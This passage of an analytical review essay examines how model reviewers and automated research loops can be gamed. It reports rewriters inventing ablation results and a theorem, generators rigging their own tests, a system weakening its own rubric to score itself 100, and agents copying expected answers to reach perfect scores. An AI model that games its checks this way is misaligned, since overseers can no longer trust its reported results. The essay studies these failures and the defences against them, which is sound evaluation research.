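| Method | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
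| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated revision of the whole paper, without an adversarial aim | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Full method | 1.53 | 1.02 |

The third method used the same number of rounds and reviews as the full method, but it applied a fixed list of common edits instead of adapting its strategy to the reviewer's complaints. It still produced more than half of the full method's gain. A loop that revises its papers after each review could therefore inflate its scores considerably even if nobody designed it to game the reviewer.

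### Which edits worked

Across all rounds, the loop kept 30.8% of its revisions. It kept 49.3% of those that repositioned the paper against earlier work and 44.9% of those that expanded the discussion of existing results. Cosmetic edits were kept at slightly below the overall rate, with 29.8% for table formatting, 27.8% for local polishing and 26.5% for adding an algorithm box. Yang and colleagues conclude that reframing a paper works better than polishing it.

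Their own figures include an exception. They class removing self-deprecating words such as "modest" and "preliminary" as a surface edit, but the loop kept 40.0% of revisions that included it. It kept fewer of the revisions that rewrote the abstract (37.4%) or strengthened the list of contributions (36.8%), both of which count as reframing. Most rounds combined several edits, so these rates can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

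Attempts to address criticism were much less reliable than attempts to add praise. According to a model that compared the reviews before and after each round, praise increased in 86.1% of rounds, while criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in the other 31.6%. Of the rounds with a higher score, 15.8% also had harsher criticism. As with o3's integrity warnings, the score did not always match the written criticism.

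These comparisons depend on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three reviewers. In a check on pairs of human reviews with clearly different ratings, it correctly identified which review had the higher rating at least 85% of the time.

One paper that Yang and colleagues describe in detail went from a score of 3 to 6. It proposed a way to measure the quality of simplified representations of data, and the original review listed its use of only two datasets as a weakness. The revised paper called them "complementary data regimes". The new review repeated this phrase as a strength, though it kept a milder criticism of the narrow scope. It dropped three of the six original weaknesses and softened the other three, although the revision added no experiments. The two new weaknesses in the review matched limitations that the revised paper had disclosed.

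### How much of the science stayed fixed

Three human annotators compared 30 pairs of original and revised papers without knowing which was which. They rated five aspects of each pair from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same). The study counted a pair as having the same scientific content if it averaged at least eight points out of ten, and 20 of the 30 pairs did. The experimental setup scored 1.93 and the methods 1.87, but the conclusions and main claims scored 0.97.

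Yang and colleagues treat this as evidence that only the framing changed, not the science. That seems generous, because what a paper claims is part of its science. The audit did not record whether the claims became stronger or weaker. If they became stronger on the same evidence, the revised papers were less sound than the originals, and a good reviewer should have scored them lower. So "presentation-only" is not quite accurate for a third of the audited pairs, but this does not make the reviewers seem any more reliable.

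The study also tested whether the gains carried over to a reviewer not involved in the revisions. On a smaller subset, papers gained 1.42 points on average with the reviewer they had been revised for. With a model from the other company, the average gain was about 0.57 points, and in one combination it was only 0.13. Using a different company's model for the final score would remove much of the inflation, though probably not all of it.

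### A single rewrite

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper method they call paper laundering. They took 60 random ICLR 2026 submissions, had a model review each one, and then gave the paper and its review to a rewriting model, which rewrote the whole paper once. They tested 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

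Rewriting raised the average score by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale and cost about $0.25 per paper. The increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter, and the GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits earlier findings that models favor text from their own family.

The rewriting model was supposed to change only the writing, but it did not always do so. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers that had gained at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as a more confident abstract or a longer list of contributions. But one paper had a new ablation study with invented accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem with no corresponding proof in the original. The rewriter had to respond to criticism of the experiments without being able to run any. We can't tell how much of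 the 0.45 points came from invented content, because the five inspected papers were a small sample chosen for their large gains.

On the study's 60 original papers, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers. But the models' scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the human scores, and a single rewrite could raise scores from both companies' models, so agreement between models on a panel may not mean that they recognize quality. The low correlation with human scores is weak evidence against the models, because human scores are so noisy.

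### Could the revised papers simply be better?

A clearer paper may deserve a higher score, so a rise in score after a rewrite is not necessarily evidence of gaming. A reviewer can reasonably trust a method more after understanding it, and human reviewers presumably reward good writing too.

This objection does little to weaken Jiang and colleagues' results, because clear writing can't make an invented experiment valid. It matters more for the other two studies.

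Yang and colleagues partly answer it with their results on different edits. If clarity were driving the gains, local polishing should have worked well, and it didn't. In the paper that went from 3 to 6, the soundness and contribution ratings rose along with the presentation rating, although the methods and data were the same. Still, an expanded discussion can make a paper easier to understand, so comparing reframing with polishing does not completely separate clarity from persuasion.

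Baumann and colleagues found that the average rewrite added 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. It also added 34 words of emphasis, such as "robust", and removed 23. They take this as a sign that the changes were mostly stylistic, but hedging can make a claim more accurate, and a word count can't show whether it did. They also argue that a rewrite with no human oversight puts authors at risk of misconduct. That is a good reason to avoid the practice, but it doesn't explain the higher scores.

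The most direct control, which neither study used, would be to have human experts score both versions without knowing which was which. If their scores rose as much as the models' did, clearer writing would be a plausible explanation. The annotators in Yang and colleagues' audit judged only whether the content matched. The two experiments show that model scores move substantially without new evidence, but they do not establish that model reviewers are easier to sway than human ones.

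### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

All of these experiments used reviewers that did not change. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* uses a mathematical model of a research community to study what happens when reviewers also adapt.

Authors in the model choose between acceptance-oriented work, which they design to pass review, and exploratory work, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on cheap signs of quality such as presentation or an automated score. Humans and AI systems can follow any of these strategies. Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented work and y the share of reviews that use proxies. A strategy spreads when it pays better than the alternative:

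dx/dt = x(1 − x)(α + βy)

dy/dt = ρy(1 − y)(γ + κx)

The term α + βy is the extra payoff to an author from acceptance-oriented work, and γ + κx is the extra payoff to a reviewer from using proxies. The constant ρ sets how fast reviewers adapt compared with authors. The central assumption is that β and κ are both positive, so proxy reviewing makes acceptance-oriented work more attractive, and more of that work makes proxies more attractive by adding to reviewers' load.

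In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 and exploratory work costs 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and proxy reviewers do the reverse. An author's expected payoff is then:

| | Careful review | Proxy review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented work | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
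| Exploratory work | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |

This gives α = −0.1 and β = 0.4, so authors prefer acceptance-oriented work once more than a quarter of reviews use proxies. With γ = −0.2 and κ = 0.4, reviewers prefer proxies once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work. The community almost always ends up at one of two extremes: either all authors explore and all reviewers review carefully, or none do. Which extreme it reaches depends on where it started and how quickly each side adapts.

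The model represents the gap between quality and score with a separate measure of scientific value, which doesn't affect anyone's behavior. Suppose an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6. The venue accepts 65% of submissions at both extremes, careful review and review by proxies, but the value per submission is 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 with careful review and 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 with proxies. A count of publications would not reveal this 40% loss.

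That loss depends entirely on the assumed values. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 each, the proxy extreme would produce 0.78 and be the better one, with the same behavior. The numbers are illustrative, not estimated from data, so the model shows how a community could get stuck but can't be used to predict whether a real one will.

In the example, using independently funded careful reviews to get unstuck would be expensive. They would have to decide the outcome of more than 75% of submissions before exploratory work was better rewarded even when all other reviewers used proxies. Rewarding careful reviewing could also work, and the reward could end once enough authors and reviewers had switched.

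The three experiments support one part of the model by showing that an automated assessment can reward work without a matching gain in evidence. They don't measure β, which would require acceptance rates for both kinds of work under both kinds of review, and nobody gave the fabricated or rewritten papers a careful human review.

Most research loops have a fixed reviewer, so only the equation for authors applies. With a fixed proxy reviewer, acceptance-oriented work gets 0.3 more reward per paper in the example, and a generator that follows the reviewer's score will drift toward it. With a careful reviewer, exploratory work gets the higher reward, but only while both kinds of work produce papers at the same rate. If acceptance-oriented work yields two papers in the time exploratory work yields one, its reward is 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 against 0.45. A loop that can write papers very quickly may therefore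 need a limit on submissions as well as a better reviewer.

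## ZTARE: a meta-judge that takes program output as its evidence

Rewording alone was enough to raise a model reviewer's score, so one remedy is to stop treating wording as evidence. Daniel Alami, who publishes a newsletter as danielalami, built ZTARE (Zero-Trust Adversarial Reasoning Engine) to do this. It covers subjects that usually have no experiment to run, such as business strategy, economics and theoretical physics, and requires each thesis to include a numerical claim that a program can attack. According to Reletter's *Daniel’s Substack*, a directory entry for the newsletter, the project grew out of a question Alami had during his MBA about how to build a process that makes people more truth-seeking and not merely more persuasive.

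### One round of the loop

Alami calls the generator the Mutator and the critics' stage the Firing Squad. A round goes like this:

1. The generator drafts a thesis and includes a Python test that should fail if the thesis is false.
2. The system creates three critics with specialties that suit the topic.
3. The critics try to refute the thesis. They can't see the scoring rubric, and they must write and run Python code to support their criticism.
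4. The meta-judge reads the thesis and the output of the critics' programs. It gives a score out of 100 and names the weakest mathematical step.
5. The generator rewrites the thesis, and the next round begins.

Because the critics can't see the rubric, they presumably attack whatever is weakest, not just whatever would lose points. They also have to run code, so they can't win with a vague objection.

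The meta-judge may accept only a program's normal output (stdout) and error messages (stderr) as evidence. But it also reads the thesis, because it needs to know which claim a printed figure such as 37% bears on. The evidence rule therefore seems to be an instruction to a language model, not a hard gate. Persuasive wording could still affect how the judge interprets the output, just as reframed papers earned higher scores on unchanged data in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Testing this would require giving the judge a plain and a persuasive version of the same thesis with identical program output. Alami doesn't report such a test.

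One of his physics examples shows how much interpretation the output can need. The critics used pint, a Python library that tracks units. He writes that their scripts proved the theory needed 10^62 more joules than exist in the observable universe, and that this triggered a DimensionalityError. Pint raises that error when a calculation mixes incompatible units, for example by adding joules to meters, not when a quantity is too large. The error is evidence of a unit mistake in the thesis or in the critic's own script. Evidence of an energy shortage would have to come from elsewhere in the output. A meta-judge that took the error as proof of a shortage would get the physics wrong even though it followed the evidence rule.

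### The reversed assertion

Alami first asked the system to show mathematically that consciousness is a mechanical necessity. The generator's script compared an amount of information in the universe, which it called "bloat" and estimated at 10^60 bits, with a physical maximum of 10^122 bits. The test was a single line:

`assert total_bloat > I_limit, "Universe is stable."`

One critic pointed out that 10^60 is not greater than 10^122. It accused the generator of deliberately reversing the comparison so the script would report a pass, and called this "Information Embezzlement".

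The accusation doesn't fit the code. A Python assert statement does nothing if its condition is true, but if the condition is false, it stops the program and prints the message as an error. Since 10^60 > 10^122 is false, the line as printed would stop the script with an AssertionError and the message "Universe is stable." The script would continue only if the comparison were reversed to total_bloat < I_limit.

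The post may have the sign reversed, another part of the script may have caught the error and printed a pass anyway, or the critic may have misread an honest test. If the thesis was that the universe would exceed its information limit without consciousness, then the bloat must be larger than the limit, and the printed line checks for that and fails. In that case, the generator's test refuted its thesis, and the critic mistook the refutation for fraud.

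Whichever is right, the critic raised the problem after reading the source code. If the comparison had been the other way round, the script would have run without error, and a judge that looked only at the output would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The example is good evidence that somebody should read the test, but it doesn't show that program output is enough on its own.

### Tests written by the party being tested

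ZTARE has the generator supply a test because a claim is easier to attack when it comes with one. Passing the test is weak evidence, though, because the generator chooses what to test and can rewrite the script until it passes.

Suppose 10% of theses are sound, and that 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones pass their own tests. A pass then raises the chance that a thesis is sound from 10% to 10.5%. Suppose also that 73% of sound theses and 10% of unsound ones survive the critics' counter-tests. Surviving raises the chance from 10% to 45%. Surviving a counter-test is stronger evidence than passing a thesis's own tests because unsound theses are much less likely than sound ones to survive it.

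In a second post, Alami, in *Cognitive Camouflage*, reports nine strategies that generators used to pass their own tests without proving their claims. He found them in 453 logs of debates between generators and critics, covering six subject areas and generators from three model families. His description makes four of the nine clear:

| Strategy | How the script passes |
|---|---|
| Cooked Book RNG | Later periods in a simulation get easier conditions than earlier ones |
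| Assert Narrowing | The test covers only a range in which the chosen input can't fail |
| Dimensional Correction Factor | A hidden factor rescues a calculation whose units don't work out |
| Straw Man Design | The script compares the preferred option with one designed to lose |

He lists the other five by name only: Blame Shield, Float Masking, Fake AutoDiff, Impossible Probability Generation and Gravity Constant Fabrication.

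Cooked Book RNG is named after the random-number generator. In the example, the thesis claimed that a model was improving over time, and the script was supposed to show this by simulation. For the second quarter, the script drew the model's errors at random between 50% and 70% of the average error. Those draws average 60%, so the errors come out about 40% below average whatever the model does. A comment in the code described this as the system improving.

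A counter-test for this trick could replace the learning component with one that does nothing and rerun the simulation. If the errors still fall by 40%, the improvement came from the simulated data. In a similar check called mutation testing, programmers break a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail.

Someone still has to suspect the one line that produced the result. Alami says these scripts were hard to catch because they contained real variables and equations, so a reader could approve the whole script without noticing that line. He calls this "cognitive camouflage".

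The 453 is a count of logs, not of cheating scripts. Alami does not say how many logs contained each strategy, or whether several logs came from the same run, so we can't infer from the figure how often generators game their own tests. The logs do suggest that the strategies are not limited to one subject or one company's model.

In ordinary programming, held-out tests deal with much of this problem. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of gaming in programming tasks, combines them with model judges, human review and a check for edits to the test files. Some models it tested hard-coded the expected answers to the test cases. Its results suggest that the best detection method depends on whether the goal is to keep gamed work from distorting the scores or to find every instance of gaming for study.

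A held-out test requires someone to know the correct behavior in advance. That is possible for a sorting function but not for a thesis on the necessity of consciousness. ZTARE instead has critics write their tests after the thesis is drafted, so the generator can't adapt that draft to them.

But a critic also chooses its own test, and the only task of ZTARE's critics is to refute the thesis. Their programs can contain bugs, wrong inputs or unfair comparisons, just as the generator's can. If each of three critics independently has a 10% chance of "refuting" a sound thesis with a faulty program, the thesis has a 73% chance of getting through one round without a false refutation and a 4% chance of getting through ten. The meta-judge may detect some of the faulty programs, but a judge that can accept only program output as evidence has little basis for explaining why an output is irrelevant.

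### A thesis about the solvency of AI companies

In a longer example from Alami's first post, the system had to predict whether companies that sell access to proprietary models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would stay solvent over the following 36 months.

The first thesis predicted that the proprietary company would soon go bankrupt. Its script assumed that the price of using open models, which anyone can host, would fall to a floor of $0.40 per million tokens. A critic found that the generator's own source data gave a current price of $3.50 for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. When the critic reran the script with $3.50, it showed the company earning a 37% return on invested capital (yearly operating profit after tax as a share of the money invested in the business). The meta-judge accused the generator of "cooking the books", and the score dropped to 25.

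This counter-test was useful because it showed that the conclusion depended on one price, which the generator had not justified. A reader of the prose might easily have missed that. But the test did not show that the thesis was false. The thesis was about the next three years, and prices can fall a long way in that time. The $0.40 was a forecast, while the $3.50 was a current price, nearly nine times higher. A better program would have tried the full range of prices between the two and reported where the company stopped making money. How likely that price was could then be judged separately. If the low score depended on the "real" price being the right one for a forecast, this may have been a false rejection, at least in part.

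After several rounds without improvement, the system forced the generator to change its approach. According to the new thesis, large firms pay for proprietary models partly because these come in an environment that meets their rules on data and security. Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS can host open models in the same virtual private cloud, a part of the provider's systems reserved for one customer. Proprietary models would then lose their compliance advantage, and the cloud providers would steer new business to their own, more profitable service. The generator's script started with a valuation of $157 billion and calculated that it would collapse if new growth stopped. The thesis predicted a "massive down-round by Q4 2026", and the meta-judge gave it 90 out of 100.

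A down-round is a funding round that values a company below its previous one. Most of that quarter is over, so the prediction can be compared with OpenAI's valuations. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced on 31 March 2026 that it had closed a round at $852 billion. The next round came in November. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI had by then received about $11 billion of a planned $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation. OpenAI had first hoped to raise $30 billion or more at $1.4 trillion, though *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) puts the valuation it first sought at $1.5 trillion.

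| Figure | Valuation |
|---|---|
| Used in the thesis | $157 billion |
| Round that OpenAI announced in March 2026 | $852 billion |
| First sought for the next round | $1.4 to $1.5 trillion |
| Reported for the November 2026 payment | $1.25 trillion |

The November valuation is lower than OpenAI wanted but about 47% higher than its previous one, so this is not a down-round. The Rio Times found no written statement from OpenAI about the new round, and it was unclear whether the two valuations used the same method. One may include the newly raised money while the other doesn't, but even after subtracting the full $20 billion, the increase is 44%.

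The round was still open in early December. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had extended the round. The prediction would come true only if the price fell by about a third before the end of the year.

So far, the reason given for the prediction, a lack of growth, also looks wrong. OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters, to $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC for the funding round. However, business with large firms, which the thesis was about, could be weaker than total revenue suggests. The same report gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, more than the revenue. The 36 months also have more than two years to run, so the original question about solvency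 remains open.

The counter-tests missed at least one outdated figure. The script used a $157 billion valuation for OpenAI, but Alami's post appeared at about the time OpenAI announced the round that valued it at $852 billion, more than five times as much. The run may have been older than the post, but none of the counter-tests he describes flagged the $157 billion figure.

Even with a current valuation, the script could show only that the valuation would collapse if new growth stopped. Whether growth would stop depended on what cloud providers and their customers did, and no program in the sandbox could measure that. Such forecasts usually depend on several assumptions like this one. Five independent assumptions, each 80% likely, have only a 33% chance of all being true, even if the code that connects them is perfect.

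Alami acknowledges that a thesis that survives ten rounds is more internally consistent but not necessarily more probable, and writes that the system produces "hardened theses, not calibrated ones". One apparently failed forecast is not a fair measure of the system's accuracy, but it does show that a score of 90 from this meta-judge does not mean a 90% chance of being right.

### A rubric that the generator could change

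ZTARE also had an option called auto-evolve, which could rewrite the grading rubric to make it harder when a thesis reached a perfect score. Raising the difficulty is reasonable because scores can't guide further improvement once every attempt gets full marks.

Alami reports that, on the physics problem, the system used the option to rewrite the rubric so that a perfect thesis only had to explain why apples fall from trees. It then produced a paragraph on Newtonian gravity, gave itself 100 out of 100 and ended the run.

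A loop that keeps whatever raises the score will keep an easier rubric if it happens to write one. That is enough to explain the outcome without assuming, as Alami does, that the AI realized it could not prove its thesis and attacked the instructions instead. It matters more that the system could write an easier rubric at all. It was meant to change the rubric only after a perfect score, and only to make it harder, but evidently no code enforced either condition.

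He then added a rule he calls a Stagnation Trigger. If the score has not improved after three rounds, the system can't change the rubric and must try a structurally different thesis. This rule led to the second thesis about AI companies. It also blocks the apple trick when the system is stuck, which is when he saw it happen.

Under the rule as Alami describes it, the system could still weaken the rubric during the first two rounds or after a small real improvement. The rule also depends on comparing scores between rounds, but the scores are not comparable if the rubric has changed. A rise from 60 to 80 may come from a better thesis or from an easier rubric. He does not say whether the rubric changed before the compliance thesis scored 90.

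One simple safeguard would be to score every final thesis under the original rubric as well as the latest one. The paragraph on gravity would presumably have failed the original rubric, since it did not address consciousness. Another safeguard is to keep the rubric in a file that the generator has no permission to edit.

Letting a model revise its instructions worked better in other experiments. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), several language models did creative-writing and coding tasks under rubrics that contained a loophole, and they exploited it in 50 to 70% of cases. The models then corrected the rubric and wrote a final answer under the new version. This reduced the gaming by more than 90%, to at most about 5 to 7% of cases.

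The two results are compatible. In ZTARE, weakening the rubric immediately produced a perfect score and ended the run. In the self-correction experiments, the revised rubric seems to have been only a step towards a final answer, so the models had little to gain from leaving the loophole. Whether a system can safely edit its own rubric probably depends on whether an easier rubric gets it a better score.

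### Gemini and Claude against the counter-tests

Alami also compared the counter-tests with two model judges, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, on 13 cases of gaming. In the first experiment, the judges saw eight scripts without the surrounding thesis and had to say whether each one demonstrated the mechanism it was supposed to. In the second, they saw five whole theses, with the prose and code together.

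| Material | Gemini fooled | Claude fooled | Counter-tests fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 scripts alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 whole theses | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini gave the five theses an average of 84.8 out of 100, and several scored between 95 and 97. Alami concludes that coherent prose and a plausible story made broken proofs harder for a judge to recognize, and that running counter-tests is much more robust because it tests behavior rather than presentation.

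The first part of that conclusion agrees with the experiments on rewritten papers, but the samples here are too small to establish it. Gemini missed 25% of the scripts and 80% of the theses. If adding the prose made no difference, a gap at least this unlikely would occur about 10% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Some scripts may have come from the same theses, which would make the comparison more informative than the test assumes, but Alami doesn't say how the two sets overlap.

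The perfect record of the counter-tests leaves just as much uncertainty. For a method that catches n cases out of n, the lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the rate p at which p^n = 0.025. With five cases,

p = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48

A method that catches only 48% of bad theses would catch five out of five about once in 40 tries. With eight out of eight, the lower bound on the catch rate is 63%. Raising it to 90% takes about 35 cases in a row without a miss.

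These calculations also assume that the cases are a random sample of gamed theses, but they may not be. The nine strategies came from logs of debates in which critics attacked the theses with programs. If strategies were collected only when a counter-test exposed them, any gamed thesis that fooled the critics would be missing, and the counter-tests would be certain to catch every case in the collection. Gemini and Claude, by contrast, had to find the faults unaided. Alami doesn't explain how he chose the eight scripts or the five theses, or say whether counter-tests had already flagged them. ZTARE's documentation describes the strategies in his paper as "caught by adversarial execution", which makes it more likely that they had.

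The experiments also included no sound theses, as far as Alami's account goes, so they can't measure false rejections. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 13 out of 13. This concern is realistic, because o3 flagged most of the real papers too when Jiang and colleagues asked it only to look for fabrication. Alami says that Claude "remained skeptical" of all five theses, but it may have recognized the flaws or it may be skeptical of most things. The same doubt applies to three critics told to destroy whatever they read.

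Even taken at face value, the results don't show that running code works better than reading it. Claude read the same prose as Gemini for the same five theses and caught as many as the counter-tests did. Adding counter-tests would have helped a user with Gemini as the judge a lot, but switching to Claude might have helped as much. Zubeldia and colleagues also found large differences between models given the same prompt.

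Alami does not name the versions of Gemini and Claude, or say which model wrote the five theses. If Gemini wrote them, part of the difference between the two judges may come from judges favoring text from their own family. He also does not name the model that served as meta-judge and read the counter-tests' output. If it was Gemini, which missed four theses without the output and none with it, the improvement would be good evidence that execution output helps a weak judge. If it was Claude, we learn very little, because Claude caught all five without any output.

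To separate these effects, an experiment would give each judge the same theses twice, once with the program output and once without it. Half of the theses should be sound. The best controls would pair a rigged thesis with a version in which an expert had repaired the rigged line and left the prose almost unchanged, because a judge could then get both right only by understanding the code. Someone other than the critics would have to choose and label the theses before any counter-test ran.

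### Changes in the later design

Alami has since released ZTARE as a public Python package. Version 1.2.4 is broader than the original loop and can compare the claims in a report, dataset or product plan with the user's own source files. It now separates generation, adversarial review, scoring and the fixed checks, on the principle that the model proposing a claim should not grade it.

The documentation recommends that the generator and the judge come from different model families. An optional setting stops the run if both come from the same provider. Using different families deals with judges' bias towards their own family, but probably not with all shared errors, since Hossain and colleagues found that judges from three different companies were often wrong on the same items.

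The package also adds hard gates. One blocks a run before the first call to a model unless the project description, the state of the evidence and a set of launch checks agree. Another requires every element of the final report to match, word for word, a claim that has survived the earlier stages. If a model then polishes the text, the system accepts the new version only if each sentence still traces back to such a claim. This guards against the kind of rewriting in which a model invents an ablation study to satisfy a reviewer. But the gate checks only where a sentence came from, so a false claim that survived the critics would pass.

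The software also labels each claim in a document as supported by evidence, contradicted by it or an untested assumption, and ranks the assumptions by how much the decision would change if they were different. For the thesis about AI companies, these features could have put the $0.40 price and the end of OpenAI's growth near the top of a list of things to find out, which would have given a reader more information than a score of 90.

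The package documentation is more cautious than the newsletter. The newsletter's first post ends by describing language models turned into "verified engines of logic". The documentation says that the software does not guarantee truth, that a high score does not prove a discovery and that the current gates miss some kinds of failure. It also warns that a program can run correctly while assuming what it is supposed to prove.

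Almost all the evidence about ZTARE comes from Alami. Besides the newsletter and the package, he lists five papers, four with links to SSRN, a website where researchers post papers without peer review. One paper presents the nine strategies, and another describes how he turned past failures into fixed rules for later runs. No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison with Gemini and Claude, and external review is "still sparse", according to the documentation.

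The package includes an audit that ties the catalog of gaming strategies to runnable examples, and three small demonstrations of evaluation failures that work offline without a paid model. Anyone can run these to check whether the code catches the cases it was built to catch. But measuring its error rates on new theses would require a collection of sound and unsound work that Alami's critics had no part in selecting.

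## Review loops in which fixed rules give the verdict

ZTARE's meta-judge follows its evidence rule only because its instructions tell it to. A hard gate puts the rule in ordinary code, so a judge can't ignore it. Some gates check facts about files and runs. Others apply a pass mark or a vote count to what models write about a text, and it is less clear how much those gates add.

### What a gate can check

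A gate needs something that code can compare without interpretation. Four common checks are:

| Check | How the code does it | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exit status | Reads the number a program returns when it ends, normally zero if nothing went wrong | A script that ran the wrong method, or hid its own error |
| Unchanged test files | Compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, with a stored copy | Tests that were wrong from the start |
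| Matching numbers | Looks up each figure from the paper's results table in the experiment log | The best of ten runs, reported as if it were typical |
| Minimum improvement | Compares the new score with the old one plus a margin | A lucky gain, or a real gain on a poor measure |

None of these gates can establish that an experiment was fair or that its explanation is right. Gates also reject sound work, often because of a formatting detail. A table that reports 84.3 fails an exact comparison with a log that contains 84.27, so the rule has to allow for rounding.

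### Setting a minimum improvement

Suppose the score of a single version varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The loop runs the current version and the new one five times each and compares the averages. The standard error of the difference is

√(1²/5 + 1²/5) ≈ 0.63 points

If the noise is normally distributed, a gate that requires the new average to beat the old one by more than 1.96 × 0.63 ≈ 1.24 points would pass about 2.5% of changes that do nothing. A loop that kept any higher average would pass about 50% of them.

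The stricter rule also refuses many real improvements:

| True gain | Chance of passing the 1.24-point gate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 12% |
| 1 point | 35% |
| 2 points | 89% |
| 3 points | nearly 100% |

More runs help, but they are expensive. Lowering the threshold to half a point takes 31 runs of each version.

Repeated attempts make this gate less reliable, as they do a judge. Over 100 independent comparisons, there is a 92% chance that at least one useless change passes. Reducing that chance to 5% requires raising the threshold to about 2.1 points, which would reject more than half of the changes with a true gain of 2 points.

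The 1.24-point threshold applies only if the standard deviation is known in advance. If the loop has to estimate it from the same ten runs, and the estimate is 1 point, the threshold rises to about 1.46 points. If the loop reuses the same five runs of the current version for every comparison, and those runs happened to score low, many useless changes will pass.

### Four kinds of failure in production

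Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of running prompt-optimization loops in production, where one model rewrites another model's instructions and the loop keeps a version that scores well. Nine of the ten test suites covered contracts and compliance, and the tenth code quality. Wahi sorts eleven failures into four classes.

The first class is judge bias. A model judge scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the service kept allocating memory in a busy loop and never released it. A human expert scored it 1. In another case, the judge praised code as defensive even though the code silently discarded every error.

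In the second class, the fault lies in the metric or in the harness, the software that runs the tests and computes the score. One rewrite replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then gave no ratings, and the harness filled in a 3 for each missing one. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop's fixed selection rule, working as written, adopted the placeholder.

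The third class is errors in the reference answers. A data pipeline marked contract clauses as compliant whenever certain metadata was missing, even when the human reviewer had described a violation. A model that correctly flagged missing tax clauses lost points for it, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the model's instructions.

Wahi calls the fourth class reward hacking. Agents with file access found the expected answers in earlier results and copied them. They scored 47 out of 47 on a contract suite where the same system scored 68.1% without file access. A badly written test case revealed the copying. Its expected answer treated a period in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do, so a perfect score showed that the agents had seen the answer. Wahi now plants such "canary" cases, and a perfect score triggers an audit. An agent that cheated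 on only some cases could still avoid detection.

### The judge as an adviser

From these failures, Wahi argues that a model judge's verdict should only be advisory. An optimizer keeps and builds on whatever the judge overrates, so the final decision should come from a check whose result wording cannot change.

Wahi first tried to improve the judge by rewriting its rubric. Four rounds of rewriting did not improve its exact agreement with the reference scores for 54 code directories, which started at 46.3% and fell to 42.6% after the last round. Requiring the judge to write its explanation before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%. That is 9.3 points above the previous round but only 5.6 points, or three directories, above the original. Also, a model calibrated on human scores had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores. The result is a reason to try the change, but it is weak evidence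 that rules about format work better than rules about content.

In Wahi's current system, called PROCTOR, one model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the instructions, and a third, the Teacher, judges the draft. None of them can apply it. Let S be the current instructions and p the proposed change. The system applies p only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

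M(p) is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check. These checks limit the number of edits and added examples, search for phrases that tell the target model to read files or run commands, and confirm that the instructions still load and specify the same output format. T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves. R is the measured pass rate on the training cases, and S ⊕ p is the instructions with the change applied.

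The Teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection, but the first condition also requires the Teacher's approval, so its role is more than advisory. If it wrongly rejects a draft, the rejection stands unless it approves a revised draft within three attempts.

Over about 50 iterations, the gates logged 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
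| The change told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many added examples | 2 |
| Placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 |
| A canary case passed | 1 |

The six falls in the pass rate are the best evidence for Wahi's argument. The Teacher had read and approved all six changes, missing problems that showed up when the pass rate was measured. One of the changes cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

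Wahi describes each of the 13 entries as a bad change that the gates prevented, which overstates the gates' record. The placeholder entry is the empty rubric that the early loop adopted, and Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the gate allowed one. Some of the rejected changes may have been sound.

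The rule for keeping a change also requires no minimum improvement. Most of the suites have fewer than 20 cases, and each score comes from one run, so a useless change has at least an even chance of being kept if the noise is symmetrical. On the largest suite's 19 held-out cases, the score rose by 10.5 points, which is only two cases. Wahi considers it unlikely to be a coincidence that the score on the training cases rose by a similar 11.1 points.

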